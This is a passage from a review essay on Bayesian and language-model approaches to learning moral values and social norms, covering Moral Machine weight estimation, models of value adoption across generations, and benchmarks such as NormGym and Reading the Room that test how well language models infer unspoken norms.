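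Some recent work avoids the problem of sparse answers by using only people or countries with plenty of data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses only Moral Machine visitors who gave between 100 and 500 answers. That should give much better individual estimates, but people who complete eight or more sessions may not be typical. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) follows Kim and colleagues in using moral features, but estimates 24 weights separately for each of 137 countries and leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios. With so much data a group prior is less necessary, though the weights describe a country's average and are little help in predicting any one person's judgments.

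Estimating weights also does not settle what a car should do when people disagree. Kim and colleagues set this question aside and point to *A Voting Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018), which used a voting rule to combine the learned preferences of 1.3 million visitors.

### Other dilemmas and other priors

In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) doubts that all visitors to the Moral Machine, who only click on a picture, took it seriously. Sivill refitted the hierarchical model to a laboratory experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues, in which 201 people completed a series of virtual-reality drives and had to choose which lane's occupants to hit. With six features, such as old age and self-preservation, the model predicted 82% of choices. It did better than both a model with no hierarchy and a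 model that weighted every feature equally.

This is a useful replication, but the 82% is hard to judge. Faulhaber and colleagues concluded that their drivers' decisions were largely utilitarian, so a simple rule of saving the most people would presumably have predicted many of them. The drivers also knew that nobody would be hurt. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) raises another problem for such methods, that people's moral preferences may not be stable. One session can't show whether someone would give the same answers a month later.

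Sivill found that the model's accuracy depended on the choice of prior. The model did better with looser assumptions about how closely people cluster around the group average and how strongly their weights are related. It did best, at 85.5%, when Sivill centred each person's prior halfway between the group average and that person's answers to a questionnaire on matters such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Sivill interprets these answers as people's commitment to moral rules. A simpler explanation is that people know something about their own priorities, so their answers improve the predictions.

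The model had more trouble with a set of 20 varied dilemmas, which ranged from coma patients to bear attacks. Most moral problems lack the obvious list of features that dilemmas about cars and pedestrians have. Accuracy rose as Sivill added features, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven, the fitting procedure failed to converge.

### Finding the features automatically

A language model can suggest the features instead. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a model give reasons for choosing each option in a set of moral dilemmas, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions, such as how far an action protects privacy. They then estimated how much weight each person puts on each dimension. Considering only these dimensions narrows down the explanations for a choice. As they point out, a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small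 classes and doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet.

In an experiment with 450 people, restricting the model to these dimensions predicted new choices better than restricting it to random ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues also showed participants, in plain words, what the model had inferred from each choice and let them correct it. The corrections became the centre of the prior for that person's weights, much like Sivill's questionnaire, and improved accuracy further. Two quite different experiments therefore suggest that a few direct statements can partly make up for having few observed choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method has no group level, but a group average could supply the prior for people who haven't corrected anything.

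### Finding the groups automatically

Kim and colleagues decide in advance who belongs to a group, whereas *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) lets an algorithm sort 388 agents by their choices between train routes. It assumes that the agents care about time, cost and comfort. A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of an agent's choices on average. When the algorithm could form up to three groups, it put about 262 agents in a group that favoured comfort. As with the neural network, most of the predictable behaviour was shared by all the agents, so groups had limited room to improve the predictions.

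*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a society's value system as a shared understanding of what each value means, a set of weightings of those values, and an assignment of each agent to one weighting. Agents in the same group have identical weights, whereas Kim and colleagues let individuals differ from their group's average. Using one weighting per group gives a shorter description of a society, but allowing individual variation should work better when people differ by degree.

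The meanings of the values may also be unknown. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn both the meanings and the weights from choices and sequences of actions. They have tested this only in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about a road network. In the road simulation, correlations between values made the weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it reveals little about which of the two matters more.

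### When people do the inferring

In all of these studies, an algorithm estimated the weights, but people make similar estimates about each other. Quillien and colleagues give the example of a woman who stains your scarf. You would be angrier if she had used it to wipe tomato juice off her face than if she had used it to stop her child's bleeding, though the scarf is ruined either way.

In these experiments, participants saw each partner make two choices. One was whether to give up \$2 so that someone else could have \$92. Almost anyone would do that, so most of the evidence came from the other choice. In the first study, the median correlation between a single participant's predictions and the Bayesian observer's was 0.86. This is lower than the correlation for participants' average predictions, but still high for predictions based on so little evidence.

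The observer did well partly because its prior was based on participants' expectations. Quillien and colleagues had first planned to use a prior based on how people actually play this game, but it fitted less well, though still fairly well. People may therefore update sensibly from inaccurate expectations.

The experiment on gifts from people of unknown wealth compared the Bayesian model with two simpler models in which a larger gift always implies more concern. Horner and colleagues report scores of −745 for the Bayesian model and −1,129 and −1,726 for the simpler ones, where higher is better. This is a stronger result than the correlation, but they fitted the Bayesian model's parameters to the same answers used to score it and adopted its logarithmic utility function after seeing the data, whereas Quillien and colleagues set their parameters from separate tasks.

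The two experiments also gave very different priors, with an average weight of 0.55 in the earlier one and −0.55 in the best fit to the later one. A negative weight would mean that people expect a typical acquaintance to give something up in order to leave them worse off. Horner and colleagues suspect that the negative average is an artifact of the fitting procedure, and a version with a positive average fitted almost as well. Different weights can fit the answers about equally well, so a good fit doesn't establish that the weights are right.

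A fit to the Moral Machine also doesn't show how people acquired their values. The visitors were not learning while they answered, and the same weights could have come from upbringing, argument or instinct. To study learning, researchers have to give people new experience and see whether their later choices change. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* does this, and models how people learn from the consequences of their past moral decisions. In its Bayesian model, the learner estimates how often following moral rules leads to a good outcome, and how often weighing costs and benefits does. Suppose the learner starts as if each method had produced one good outcome and one bad one. If following rules then works out well three times out of four, its estimated chance of success rises from 50% to 67%. In a rival model, the learner doesn't estimate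 these probabilities, but values each option by the average reward it has brought in the past.

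## Adopting values, and how they change over generations

A learner can know exactly how much the people around it care about strangers without caring about strangers itself. For example, the children who learned the norms of an unfamiliar neighbourhood kept their own view of what people ought to do. So a theory of moral learning also has to explain how learners set their own weights.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners have "meta-values", or preferences about what values to hold, and describe two of them. Learners move towards the values of the people they care about (external alignment), and they revise their principles to fit their attachments to particular people (internal alignment).

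### Moving towards the people one values

In external alignment, the learner chooses the weights w that give the highest score on

score(w) = −Σ αᵢ × Σ (wᵖ − wᵢᵖ)²

The inner sum runs over the principles and measures how far the learner's weights would be from those it has inferred for person i. The outer sum runs over people, and αᵢ is how much the learner currently values person i. When every α is positive, the best choice is a weighted average:

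new wᵖ = Σ αᵢ × wᵢᵖ / Σ αᵢ

Suppose a child starts out attached only to a caregiver, with a strength of φ = 1. The caregiver gives the in-group principle a weight of 0.3, and the eight other members of the group give it 0.5. The child first copies the caregiver's 0.3. It now values the other eight members at 0.3 each, so it averages in their weights, which raises its own to 0.43. After a few more rounds, it settles at 0.44. If the attachment to the caregiver were ten times as strong, it would settle at 0.34. This example ignores the other principles. In the simulations too, weakly attached children end up near their group's average, and strongly attached ones resemble their caregivers.

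Adopting a principle is different from imitating behaviour. A boy who sees his mother help her sister could imitate her by helping his aunt too. If he adopts the weight she gives to kin, he will help his own sister.

Learners can also become attached to a moral exemplar, such as Martin Luther King Jr. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced an exemplar with impartial values into a simulated society that cared mostly about kin and in-group. Values shifted within one generation, and shifted more when the exemplar influenced 75% of the agents than when it influenced 25%. The change lasted, but values kept shifting only if the exemplar also influenced later generations, as happens when people retell a saint's life. The formula doesn't favour good exemplars over bad ones, so a charismatic demagogue can narrow people's concern in the same way.

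External alignment averages people's values, so it can't produce a value outside the range they already hold. If everyone in a society gives outsiders a weight between 0 and 0.1, their children will too.

### Revising principles to fit attachments

Internal alignment can take a learner outside that range. The learner compares how much it actually values each person, including any special feeling φ, with how much its principles say it should. It then chooses the weights with the highest score on

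score(w) = −Σ [αᵢ − Σ wᵖ × fᵖ(i)]²

where fᵖ(i) is 1 if principle p applies to person i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a learner knows one insider and two outsiders and has only two principles, in-group (with weight g) and all people (with weight a). It starts with g = 1 and a = 0, so it values the insider at 1 and both outsiders at 0. Then it comes to love one of the outsiders, with φ = 1. Both principles apply to the insider, but only the second applies to the outsiders, so the learner has to minimise

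(1 − g − a)² + (1 − a)² + (0 − a)²

Setting g = 1 − a makes the first term zero. The other two terms are smallest when a is halfway between 1 and 0, so both weights are 0.5.

| Person | Value under the old principles | Value including love | Value under the new principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loved outsider | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other outsider | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The learner now gives a weight of 0.5 to someone it has no feelings about, just because that person is an outsider like the one it loves. If it had known ten outsiders and loved one of them, the weight on all people would have risen only to 0.1.

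But the learner may revise the principles again. In the model, φ is added to whatever the principles already give, so the loved outsider is now worth 1.5 and the other outsider 0.5. A second revision sets a to 1, halfway between these values, and g falls to 0, so one friendship has made the learner completely impartial. In the simulations, learners optimise both kinds of alignment together, so the values of caregivers and other people limit this process.

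Hatred has the opposite effect. Suppose the learner starts out impartial, with g = 0 and a = 1, and comes to hate one outsider, with φ = −1. It now values the insider and the other outsider at 1 and the hated outsider at 0. Least squares again gives 0.5 for each weight, so the other outsider's value falls from 1 to 0.5.

With all six principles, the result depends on whom the learner loves or hates. The table shows how the weights changed in simulations of a single learner, which started with parochial values in the love cases and impartial values in the hatred cases.

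| The other person | Effect of love | Effect of hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the learner's group | From kin towards in-group | Towards kin and direct reciprocity |
| Outsider in the cooperative community | Towards indirect reciprocity | Towards in-group, away from all people |
| Outsider who is not in that community | Towards all people | Away from all people |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the last kind of person a "sinner". Someone who loves a saint can copy the saint's values, but someone who loves a sinner doesn't want to copy the sinner's, and can only make sense of this love by caring about people in general. The researchers give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery, conflicts with the values Huck grew up with.

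People can also deal with such a conflict without changing their principles. A homophobic father who learns that his son is gay might decide that his son is an exception, or love him less. He might also not notice the inconsistency, or live with it. The model leaves out these responses, so it probably overestimates how often attachments change principles.

### Moral change in a simulated society

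To see how values change over time, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated successive generations of their 20 agents. Each new learner had a caregiver, watched the previous generation's decisions, inferred the values behind them and then set its own weights. The learners then became the adults the next generation watched. The society began with high weights on kin and in-group. In each generation, 5%, 15% or 25% of the agents formed a positive attachment to someone besides their caregiver.

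When agents formed these attachments at random, about half were to outsiders. At 5%, values hardly changed. At 15%, they took many generations to shift completely to the impartial principles. At 25%, the impartial principles outweighed the parochial ones within three generations.

Values changed much more slowly when agents were more likely to become attached to people they already had contact with, who were mostly from their own group. Even at a 25% rate of attachment, the impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the parochial ones. With internal alignment switched off, values barely changed at any rate of attachment.

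In a society of 20 agents, a rate of 25% means five new attachments per generation. If agents choose at random, two or three of these are to outsiders. In the earlier example of a single learner, outsiders made 13% of the decisions it saw. If the same proportion of attachments were to outsiders, fewer than one per generation would cross groups, which is close to the number when only 5% of agents form attachments at random. So the speed of change seems to depend mainly on how many attachments cross group lines.

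However, the direction of change depends on the attachments, which the researchers set by hand and assumed were all positive. If the learner in the worked example loved one outsider and hated the other equally, the two feelings would cancel out and its weights would stay the same. More contact between groups should therefore widen people's concern only if it produces more affection than hostility.

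### The moral ratchet

In another simulation, a society that started with impartial values didn't become more parochial, even though agents formed new attachments mostly within their own group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet effect." Impartial principles already value insiders, so attachments to them create no inconsistency.

In the two-principle example, this works because the weights add up to one. An insider is worth g + a, which is 1 however the learner divides the weight, so loving an insider gives the learner no reason to prefer either principle. If the weights could add up to more than one, the attachment would raise g from 0 to 1 and leave a at 1. Insiders would then count for twice as much as before, while outsiders' worth would stay the same.

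Even with the limit on the weights, the ratchet holds only for positive attachments, as the researchers acknowledge. Hatred of a single outsider can reverse it, and a demagogue can also reverse it through external alignment. So the simulation doesn't show that moral progress is hard to undo. A society that has become impartial through friendship could become parochial again after a war or a wave of crime.

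### When learners drift to their prior

Values can also change over generations without anyone wanting to change them. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied chains in which each learner infers a language from what the previous learner says, then produces examples for the next. They proved that if learners sample a language from their posterior distribution, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability as the chain grows, whatever language the first person spoke.

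The proof applies to any set of hypotheses, so it covers the lawn, where the prior probability of a rule was 20%. Suppose the first person follows the rule, and so keeps to the path 88% of the time instead of 27%, and each later person sees the previous one walk past the lawn once. A walk along the path gives a posterior of 45%, and a walk across the grass gives 4%. The second person therefore adopts the rule with a probability of

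0.88 × 0.45 + 0.12 × 0.04 = 0.40

The probability is 25% for the third person and 21% for the fourth, then settles at 20%. If each person saw five walks instead of one, the probability would fall more slowly, to 84% after one step, 61% after three and 28% after ten, but it would still end at 20%. Each learner's evidence affects only the next few people, while the prior affects every step.

The result depends on several conditions:

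- All the learners have the same hypotheses, the same prior and the same way of learning and acting.
- Each person learns from one predecessor, or from a random member of a very large population.
- Learners know how likely each kind of behaviour is under each hypothesis.
- Learners can move between hypotheses. If the evidence always identified the language with certainty, the first language would last forever.
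- No hypothesis spreads faster because it benefits the people who hold it.
- Learners sample from the posterior instead of always choosing the most probable hypothesis.

The last condition makes a large difference. After one walk, the most probable hypothesis about the lawn is always that there is no rule, so learners who choose the most probable hypothesis would lose the rule in one generation. In an example by Griffiths and Kalish, two languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and the first language has a prior of 60%. Learners who sample end up speaking it 60% of the time. By the published formula, learners who choose the most probable language end up speaking it 95% of the time. That figure would be the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a slight preference can come to dominate a culture.

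*Iterated Learning* (2007) reports an experiment in which people learned a mathematical function from the answers of previous learners. As the theory predicted, the answers converged on functions that reflected the learners' own biases. This supports the theory for a simple task, but it doesn't show that moral rules change in the same way.

In this theory, Griffiths and Kalish use the prior to cover everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and what people know from other areas, so it need not be innate. If act-based rules are common in many cultures, one possible reason is that people find them easier to learn.

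Drift to a prior is unlikely to explain the change in the simulated society of 20. Its learners differed in their attachments, learned from many people and used the most probable estimate of each person's weights, so the theorem doesn't apply. They also saw so many reliable decisions that their prior had little influence. The best evidence is that values barely changed in the runs without internal alignment, where learners made the same kind of inferences.

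### Evidence from people

People sometimes revise a principle to fit their judgment of a particular case. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people whether it would be right to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Almost everyone says no. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that one should do whatever it takes to save the most lives. They agreed less than a control group that had read other stories, and the difference remained about six hours later.

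In a second experiment, some participants didn't rate the principle until the six hours had passed. Those who had read about the transplant still agreed with it less than the control group did. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the control group would give the higher rating 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. This makes it less likely that people had just wanted to seem consistent when asked straight after the story. But these two groups had only 27 and 26 people, and about two-thirds of those who started each experiment didn't return for the second part.

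Horne and colleagues suggest that the story revealed a conflict between beliefs people already held, and that people changed one belief to restore coherence. This is similar to internal alignment, except that the conflict came from a judgment about an action rather than love for a person. The change also moved people away from an impartial principle, so it doesn't support the idea that consistency widens people's concern. People may instead not have realised that "whatever means necessary" included killing a patient, in which case the story changed how they understood the sentence more than what they believed.

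The evidence for external alignment is less direct. Magid and Schulz (2017), in *Moral alchemy*, asked 214 adults how much they, and either a loved one or an acquaintance, cared about things such as neatness, scholarship and fairness. The participants then judged how wrong people in general would think it was to neglect each one. When the other person cared more than the participant did, the average wrongness rating was 61.0 out of 100 for participants thinking of a loved one and 57.4 for those thinking of an acquaintance. Otherwise, there was no reliable difference.

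A second experiment, using a scale that ran from conventions through values to morals, found a difference of 2.5 points. These effects are small, and the main tests count each person's many ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

More importantly, Magid and Schulz were not trying to show that people adopt their loved ones' values. They give the example of a child who loves Pogs, a kind of collectible disc. A parent who snaps one in front of the child has done something wrong, even if the parent still thinks Pogs are worthless. The parent values the child's feelings rather than the Pogs. In the model, this requires only a high α for the child, not a change in the parent's principles.

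The most direct test of internal alignment would follow people as they form an attachment to someone in another group, then measure how they treat that group's other members. Neither set of experiments did this. The model predicts that people's concern will spread to outsiders they have never met, but less so if they already know many outsiders they have no feelings for.

### Whether alignment is Bayesian inference

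A learner can be right or wrong when it infers someone else's weights, because that person really has some set of weights, but there may be no correct answer when it chooses its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues present alignment as a separate part of their theory, and write both rules as utilities to maximise, not as probabilities.

External alignment could still be a form of inference. Suppose there is a correct set of moral weights, and each person's values are a noisy measurement of those weights. If the learner thinks the people it values most are the most reliable, and has no strong prior, the Bayesian estimate is the same weighted average. But loving someone is a poor reason to think they are reliable. For example, this formula would move a parent who loves their toddler most towards the toddler's values.

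Internal alignment is harder to see as inference. The model can already represent love for one outsider through φ, without changing any weights. The learner considers whether friendship explains somebody else's kindness to a few outsiders, yet it treats its own love for an outsider as a reason to revise its principles. This makes sense if the learner wants its principles to justify its feelings, but that is a claim about motivation and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

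Evidence that people infer each other's values well doesn't show that they adopt values in the way the model describes. A con artist may be excellent at working out what a victim cares about without adopting those values. The distinction also matters for the machines that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest building, which would learn values through similar meta-values. Such a machine can use Bayesian inference to work out what each person values, but its designers would still have to decide whose values should count and how much.

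An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations for external alignment. Researchers could give people evidence that someone they love has poor moral judgment, without making them love that person any less. This evidence should make people move less towards that person's values if they adopt values because they trust the person's judgment, but it should make little difference if they adopt values because they care about the person.

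## Language models as norm learners and as sources of hypotheses

Someone who has lived in several towns can guess what a new one might forbid, such as walking on the grass or feeding the ducks. The Bayesian learners described so far have no such experience, so a person has to give them a list of candidate rules or a grammar for building rules. A language model, trained on a vast amount of human writing, could supply the candidate rules instead.

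Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggested several ways a language model could assist a Bayesian learner. It could provide the prior over norms, judge whether someone's behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary language, or translate legal documents into formal rules. It could also turn a remark, such as "we don't pick from the small trees", into probabilities for different norms. The other role for a language model is to infer the norm by itself from what people do.

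### Writing programs that explain behaviour

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a system of the first kind, called ROTE. It infers the routine that an agent is following, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a record of what the agent saw and did, and writes many short Python programs that might have produced this behaviour.
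2. Each program gets a prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs.
3. ROTE runs each program on the situations the agent faced. The action that the program predicts gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε equally.
4. ROTE uses the probabilities of the agent's actual actions as the likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives each program's posterior.
5. The most probable programs predict the agent's next action, with each one's prediction weighted by its posterior.

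The small probability ε allows for slips, so one unexpected action doesn't rule out a program. Suppose that there are six possible actions, that ε is 0.1, and that the language model has written three programs. An agent takes three steps to the right and then one step down. (The priors are invented.)

| Program | Prior | After three steps right | After the step down | Next step it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
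| Keep going right | 50% | 50% | 2% | Right |
| Walk clockwise round the wall | 30% | 30% | 59% | Down |
| Three steps right, one down, repeat | 20% | 20% | 39% | Right |

The first three steps don't change the programs' probabilities, because all three programs predict those steps. The fourth step is 45 times as probable under the second or third program as under the first. ROTE would then assign a probability of 54% to another step down and 38% to a step right.

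These percentages show only how likely each program is relative to the others that the language model wrote. If the agent is looking for green blocks and none of the programs has that goal, ROTE can assign a very high probability to a wrong program.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents carry coloured blocks, and in a simulated household. ROTE predicted behaviour better than a neural network trained to copy the agents, a method that used a language model to propose goals for inverse planning, and a language model that predicted the next action directly. In the grid world, it predicted people's actions about as well as other people did, though people were better at recognising some routines, such as patrolling clockwise.

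ROTE both writes programs and weights them, so comparing it with simply asking a language model doesn't show how much Bayes' rule contributed. In another test, replacing improbable programs with new ones helped only when ROTE started with few programs, which suggests that much of its success came from good initial programs.

ROTE also learns one agent's routine rather than a norm. An agent that always leaves by the left door may just like that door. To learn a norm, the system would have to score the same rule against many agents' behaviour, as Tan and Ong's model does.

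### Learning from a few guesses

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to model how people learn. Each hypothesis pairs a description in words with a program. The prior favours short descriptions, and running the program gives the likelihood. When new evidence arrives, a language model revises some of the hypotheses, and the system then reweights them all.

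The system predicted how hard people would find each of 250 tasks in which they had to work out how one list of numbers turns into another. It used only five proposals at a time, but its predictions were far better than those of an earlier model that searched through 500,000 programs.

But a learner that considers only a few hypotheses can be misled by the order of the evidence. An exact Bayesian learner that sees the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 reaches the same conclusion whatever order they come in, because it multiplies the same likelihoods. People tend to settle on "numbers around 30" if they see 31 early, and on "multiples of three", ignoring the exception, if they see it late. The system reproduces this pattern. A newcomer who forms a theory about a town on the first day could get stuck on it in the same way.

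Other systems use language models for different parts of the calculation. In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent learns the rules of a video game partly from other players' advice. The agent keeps 20 candidate theories and resamples them by their posterior probability. After a message such as "yellow kills you", a language model makes matching rules more likely to be proposed next. Learning from advice in this way is close to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's idea of learning from remarks about norms.

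Chen and colleagues, who studied the shared burrito, used a language model to list what the two people could have done instead and to rate each option's effort and social risk. They then used a separate probabilistic model to make the inference. Listing alternatives could also help with learning norms, because the newcomer at the lawn can learn from a detour only if they know there was a shorter way.

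### *NormGym*

Li and colleagues tested language models as sources of hypotheses. Their benchmark, *NormGym*, has 50 arbitrary norms about where agents may go, when they may move, how they queue and how they share space. One norm requires everyone to leave through the left door, and another allows movement only on even-numbered turns.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café with scripted agents, at least one of which ignores the norm. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step. The newcomer then uses its final belief about the norm in new tests, where the shortest route to its goal always breaks the norm. The table shows how often newcomers completed these tests without breaking the norm.

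| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% |
| Four smaller open models | 0% to 3% | 0% to 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 91% | 89% |
| Best person on each norm | 88% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mainly had trouble finding the norm, since it usually succeeded when the researchers told it the norm. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with 290 preferences about household tasks. The strongest models made almost no errors on some kinds of task when told the preference, but did much worse when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations. The human figures in the table are less useful for comparison because they show the best of about four people on each norm, not the average person.

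To track learning, Li and colleagues had each language model write its current hypothesis about the norm at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored these 70,000 statements from 1 (an unrelated rule) to 7 (the real norm in different words). Thirty people checked 300 of the scores and agreed with 70% of them. They saw each score and the reasons for it before judging, which probably made them more likely to agree.

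The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, well short of perfect accuracy. The models kept breaking norms, so they were still receiving evidence. Li and colleagues suggest that the models settled too early on incomplete beliefs or made little use of later evidence.

The explanation for the measured levelling off is an interpretation. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses included the real norm would not settle on a rule that the sanctions kept contradicting, but one whose hypotheses left it out could settle on the best of the wrong rules. The language models may have failed to use the evidence, or they may never have generated the right rule. Researchers could test which by giving the models the list of 50 norms and asking how probable each one is.

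### The 173 moves

A lack of hypotheses explains one example less well. Between steps 40 and 96, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. The model changed its belief only after it was sanctioned itself.

*NormGym* did not include a Bayesian learner, but we can easily calculate what one would conclude. Violations in the café are always sanctioned, so a learner that knew this would reject the rule after a single unpunished move. A learner that thought only one violation in 20 leads to a sanction would also abandon the rule. If the rule existed, the probability of seeing 173 violations and no sanctions would be 0.95¹⁷³, or about 1 in 7,000, whereas without the rule the absence of sanctions would be expected.

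The comparison slightly favours the Bayesian learner, because its probabilities summarise all its observations, while the language model had access to only the last ten steps and a few older sanctions. But those ten steps would typically have contained about 30 of these moves, at about three per step.

Li and colleagues also measured what prompted the models to improve their beliefs. The models' own violations had the largest effect, other agents' violations had a smaller one, and compliant behaviour had almost none. Human participants mostly said they had relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

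If a norm applies to everyone, a Bayesian learner should learn as much from seeing another agent break it as from breaking it in the same way itself. But the two kinds of violation in the experiment may not have been equally informative. A newcomer usually tries to follow what it believes the rule to be, so when it is sanctioned, it learns that this belief is wrong or incomplete. Seeing another agent sanctioned may only confirm what the newcomer already believed.

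The presentation also differed, since the prompts described the models' own sanctions in words, whereas other agents' sanctions appeared as marks in an image. A fairer test would describe the same violation in the same way and vary only who committed it.

A small response to each compliant move is also reasonable, but a Bayesian learner's small updates would soon add up. If three doors are equally convenient, one person leaving by the left door only triples the odds that a rule requires it, compared with no rule. Five people doing so multiply those odds by 243.

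Fine-tuning a small model on some norms raised its success on similar new norms from 0% to at most 14%, but the model still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others.

### *Reading the Room*

Wynn and colleagues used a less informative sanction. In their experiment, a small language model, the newcomer, discusses 50 difficult exam questions with two other models. Those two follow one of 48 hidden norms, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol or starting with the made-up word "gramblix". If the newcomer follows the norm, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, they write only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often later.

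A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a stronger model. They then added a second language model to edit the newcomer's messages, in four versions:

- The first edited the messages to match the group's earlier conversations.
- The second wrote down a rule and then applied it.
- The third also considered what the other agents believed and expected.
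- The fourth compared the group's messages with those that had led to a refusal.

The first version followed the norm most often, about 61% of the time on average. The second followed it 6% to 63% of the time, depending on which language model did the editing.

The easiest norms were those that required adding a symbol or fixed phrase, while using a word an exact number of times was especially difficult. A newcomer may know the counting rule and still miscount, so a low score doesn't always mean that it failed to learn the norm.

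Using the first version, one model followed the rule to start with "gramblix" 62% of the time but the rule to start with "zorbax" only 2% of the time. A Bayesian learner with both rules among its hypotheses would have no obvious reason to treat them so differently.

### Copying more than the norm

Wynn and colleagues also gave the other agents habits that the group did not enforce. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the newcomer's editor inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The better an editor followed the real norm, the more of these habits it tended to copy. Versions that took sanctions into account copied somewhat fewer of them.

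Suppose a Bayesian newcomer knows the lightning bolt is required but is unsure about the other three. Each of these may or may not be required, so there are eight possibilities. If the newcomer sends all four and gets an answer, it learns nothing, because all eight possibilities predict an answer. If it sends only the lightning bolt and gets an answer, it learns that the other three are unnecessary.

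Such a newcomer might still copy everything, because including a star is the safe choice if it has no downside and leaving it out might lead to a refusal. Copying alone is therefore weak evidence against Bayesian reasoning.

To test this, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy pointless actions less when doing so has a downside, but most of the language models did not become more selective, and both their accuracy and their norm-following fell sharply. A Bayesian newcomer that took the limit into account would have a strong reason to try leaving out the sonnet.

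Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it the group enforces. This is an interpretation of the measured copying and fall in performance, but the written rules that include stars and "velmish" support it.

Results from *NormGym* suggest that the problem is not universal. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. This was an easier test because it used only norms the model had already mastered.

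Even so, the language models in *NormGym* often inferred rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, but 43% of the rules it had inferred by the end were spurious. In one case it described the queue correctly, then added spurious rules about an exit route and several areas to avoid. Such additions may do little harm if the newcomer can still reach its goal.

Explicit Bayesian learners can make this mistake too, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's did. Language models might compare better with the Bayesian learners researchers have built than with an exact Bayesian learner.

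### Beliefs, choices and better comparisons

A language model that made the right choices would not necessarily be reasoning in a Bayesian way. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that different beliefs can lead to the same choice. Special training can make a model's choices match those of a Bayesian learner, but the match does not show that the model calculates probabilities internally. The beliefs that models write down in *NormGym* may likewise differ from what produces their actions.

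People don't always match Bayesian models either. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model trained on human answers matched how people learned most rules more closely than a Bayesian model with a grammar did. But the language model never learned a few of the rules, including "same colour as another object".

A more direct comparison would fit Bayesian models to a language model's answers. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) does this for number concepts, using one version of the Bayesian model without the size principle and another without a prior. The same method could show whether a language model favours the narrower rule when it is told that three children were scolded for spilling paint, and whether it stops doing so when it is also told that the teacher comments on every incident.

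## What the priors build in and how much data the models need

The language models in *NormGym* had 200 steps to learn each norm, and the Bayesian learner in the simulated commons had 300. Such numbers are a poor basis for ranking learners, because they leave out the knowledge each learner starts with. For the Bayesian models, we can list most of that knowledge.

| Model | What it can infer | Prior | Assumed model of choice | What the learner is told | Data |
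|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partington and colleagues | Whether a rule binds one group or everyone | Even odds | Examples are random violations of the rule | Which acts are violations, size of each group | 4 violations |
| Tan and Ong | Whether one norm exists | Participants' estimates | Participants' estimates | Which norm is in question | 1 act and 1 reaction |
| Cranefield and colleagues | 1,932 norms of six types | Odds of 0.5 for each, against no norms | Random choice among permitted routes, with some violations | Goals, possible routes, rates of compliance and punishment | Up to 100 trips, with most of the gain in the first 10 |
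| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | 68 norms | 5% for each | Softmax, β = 1 | How the world works, everything the others do | 300 steps |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Weights on six principles | Normal around a group average | Softmax, β = 5 | Exact payoffs, kinship, group membership | 500 to 2,000 decisions |
| Kim and colleagues | Weights on 18 features | Normal around a group average | Softmax, β = 1 | Who would die in each case | 8 answers per person |

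### What "few" means

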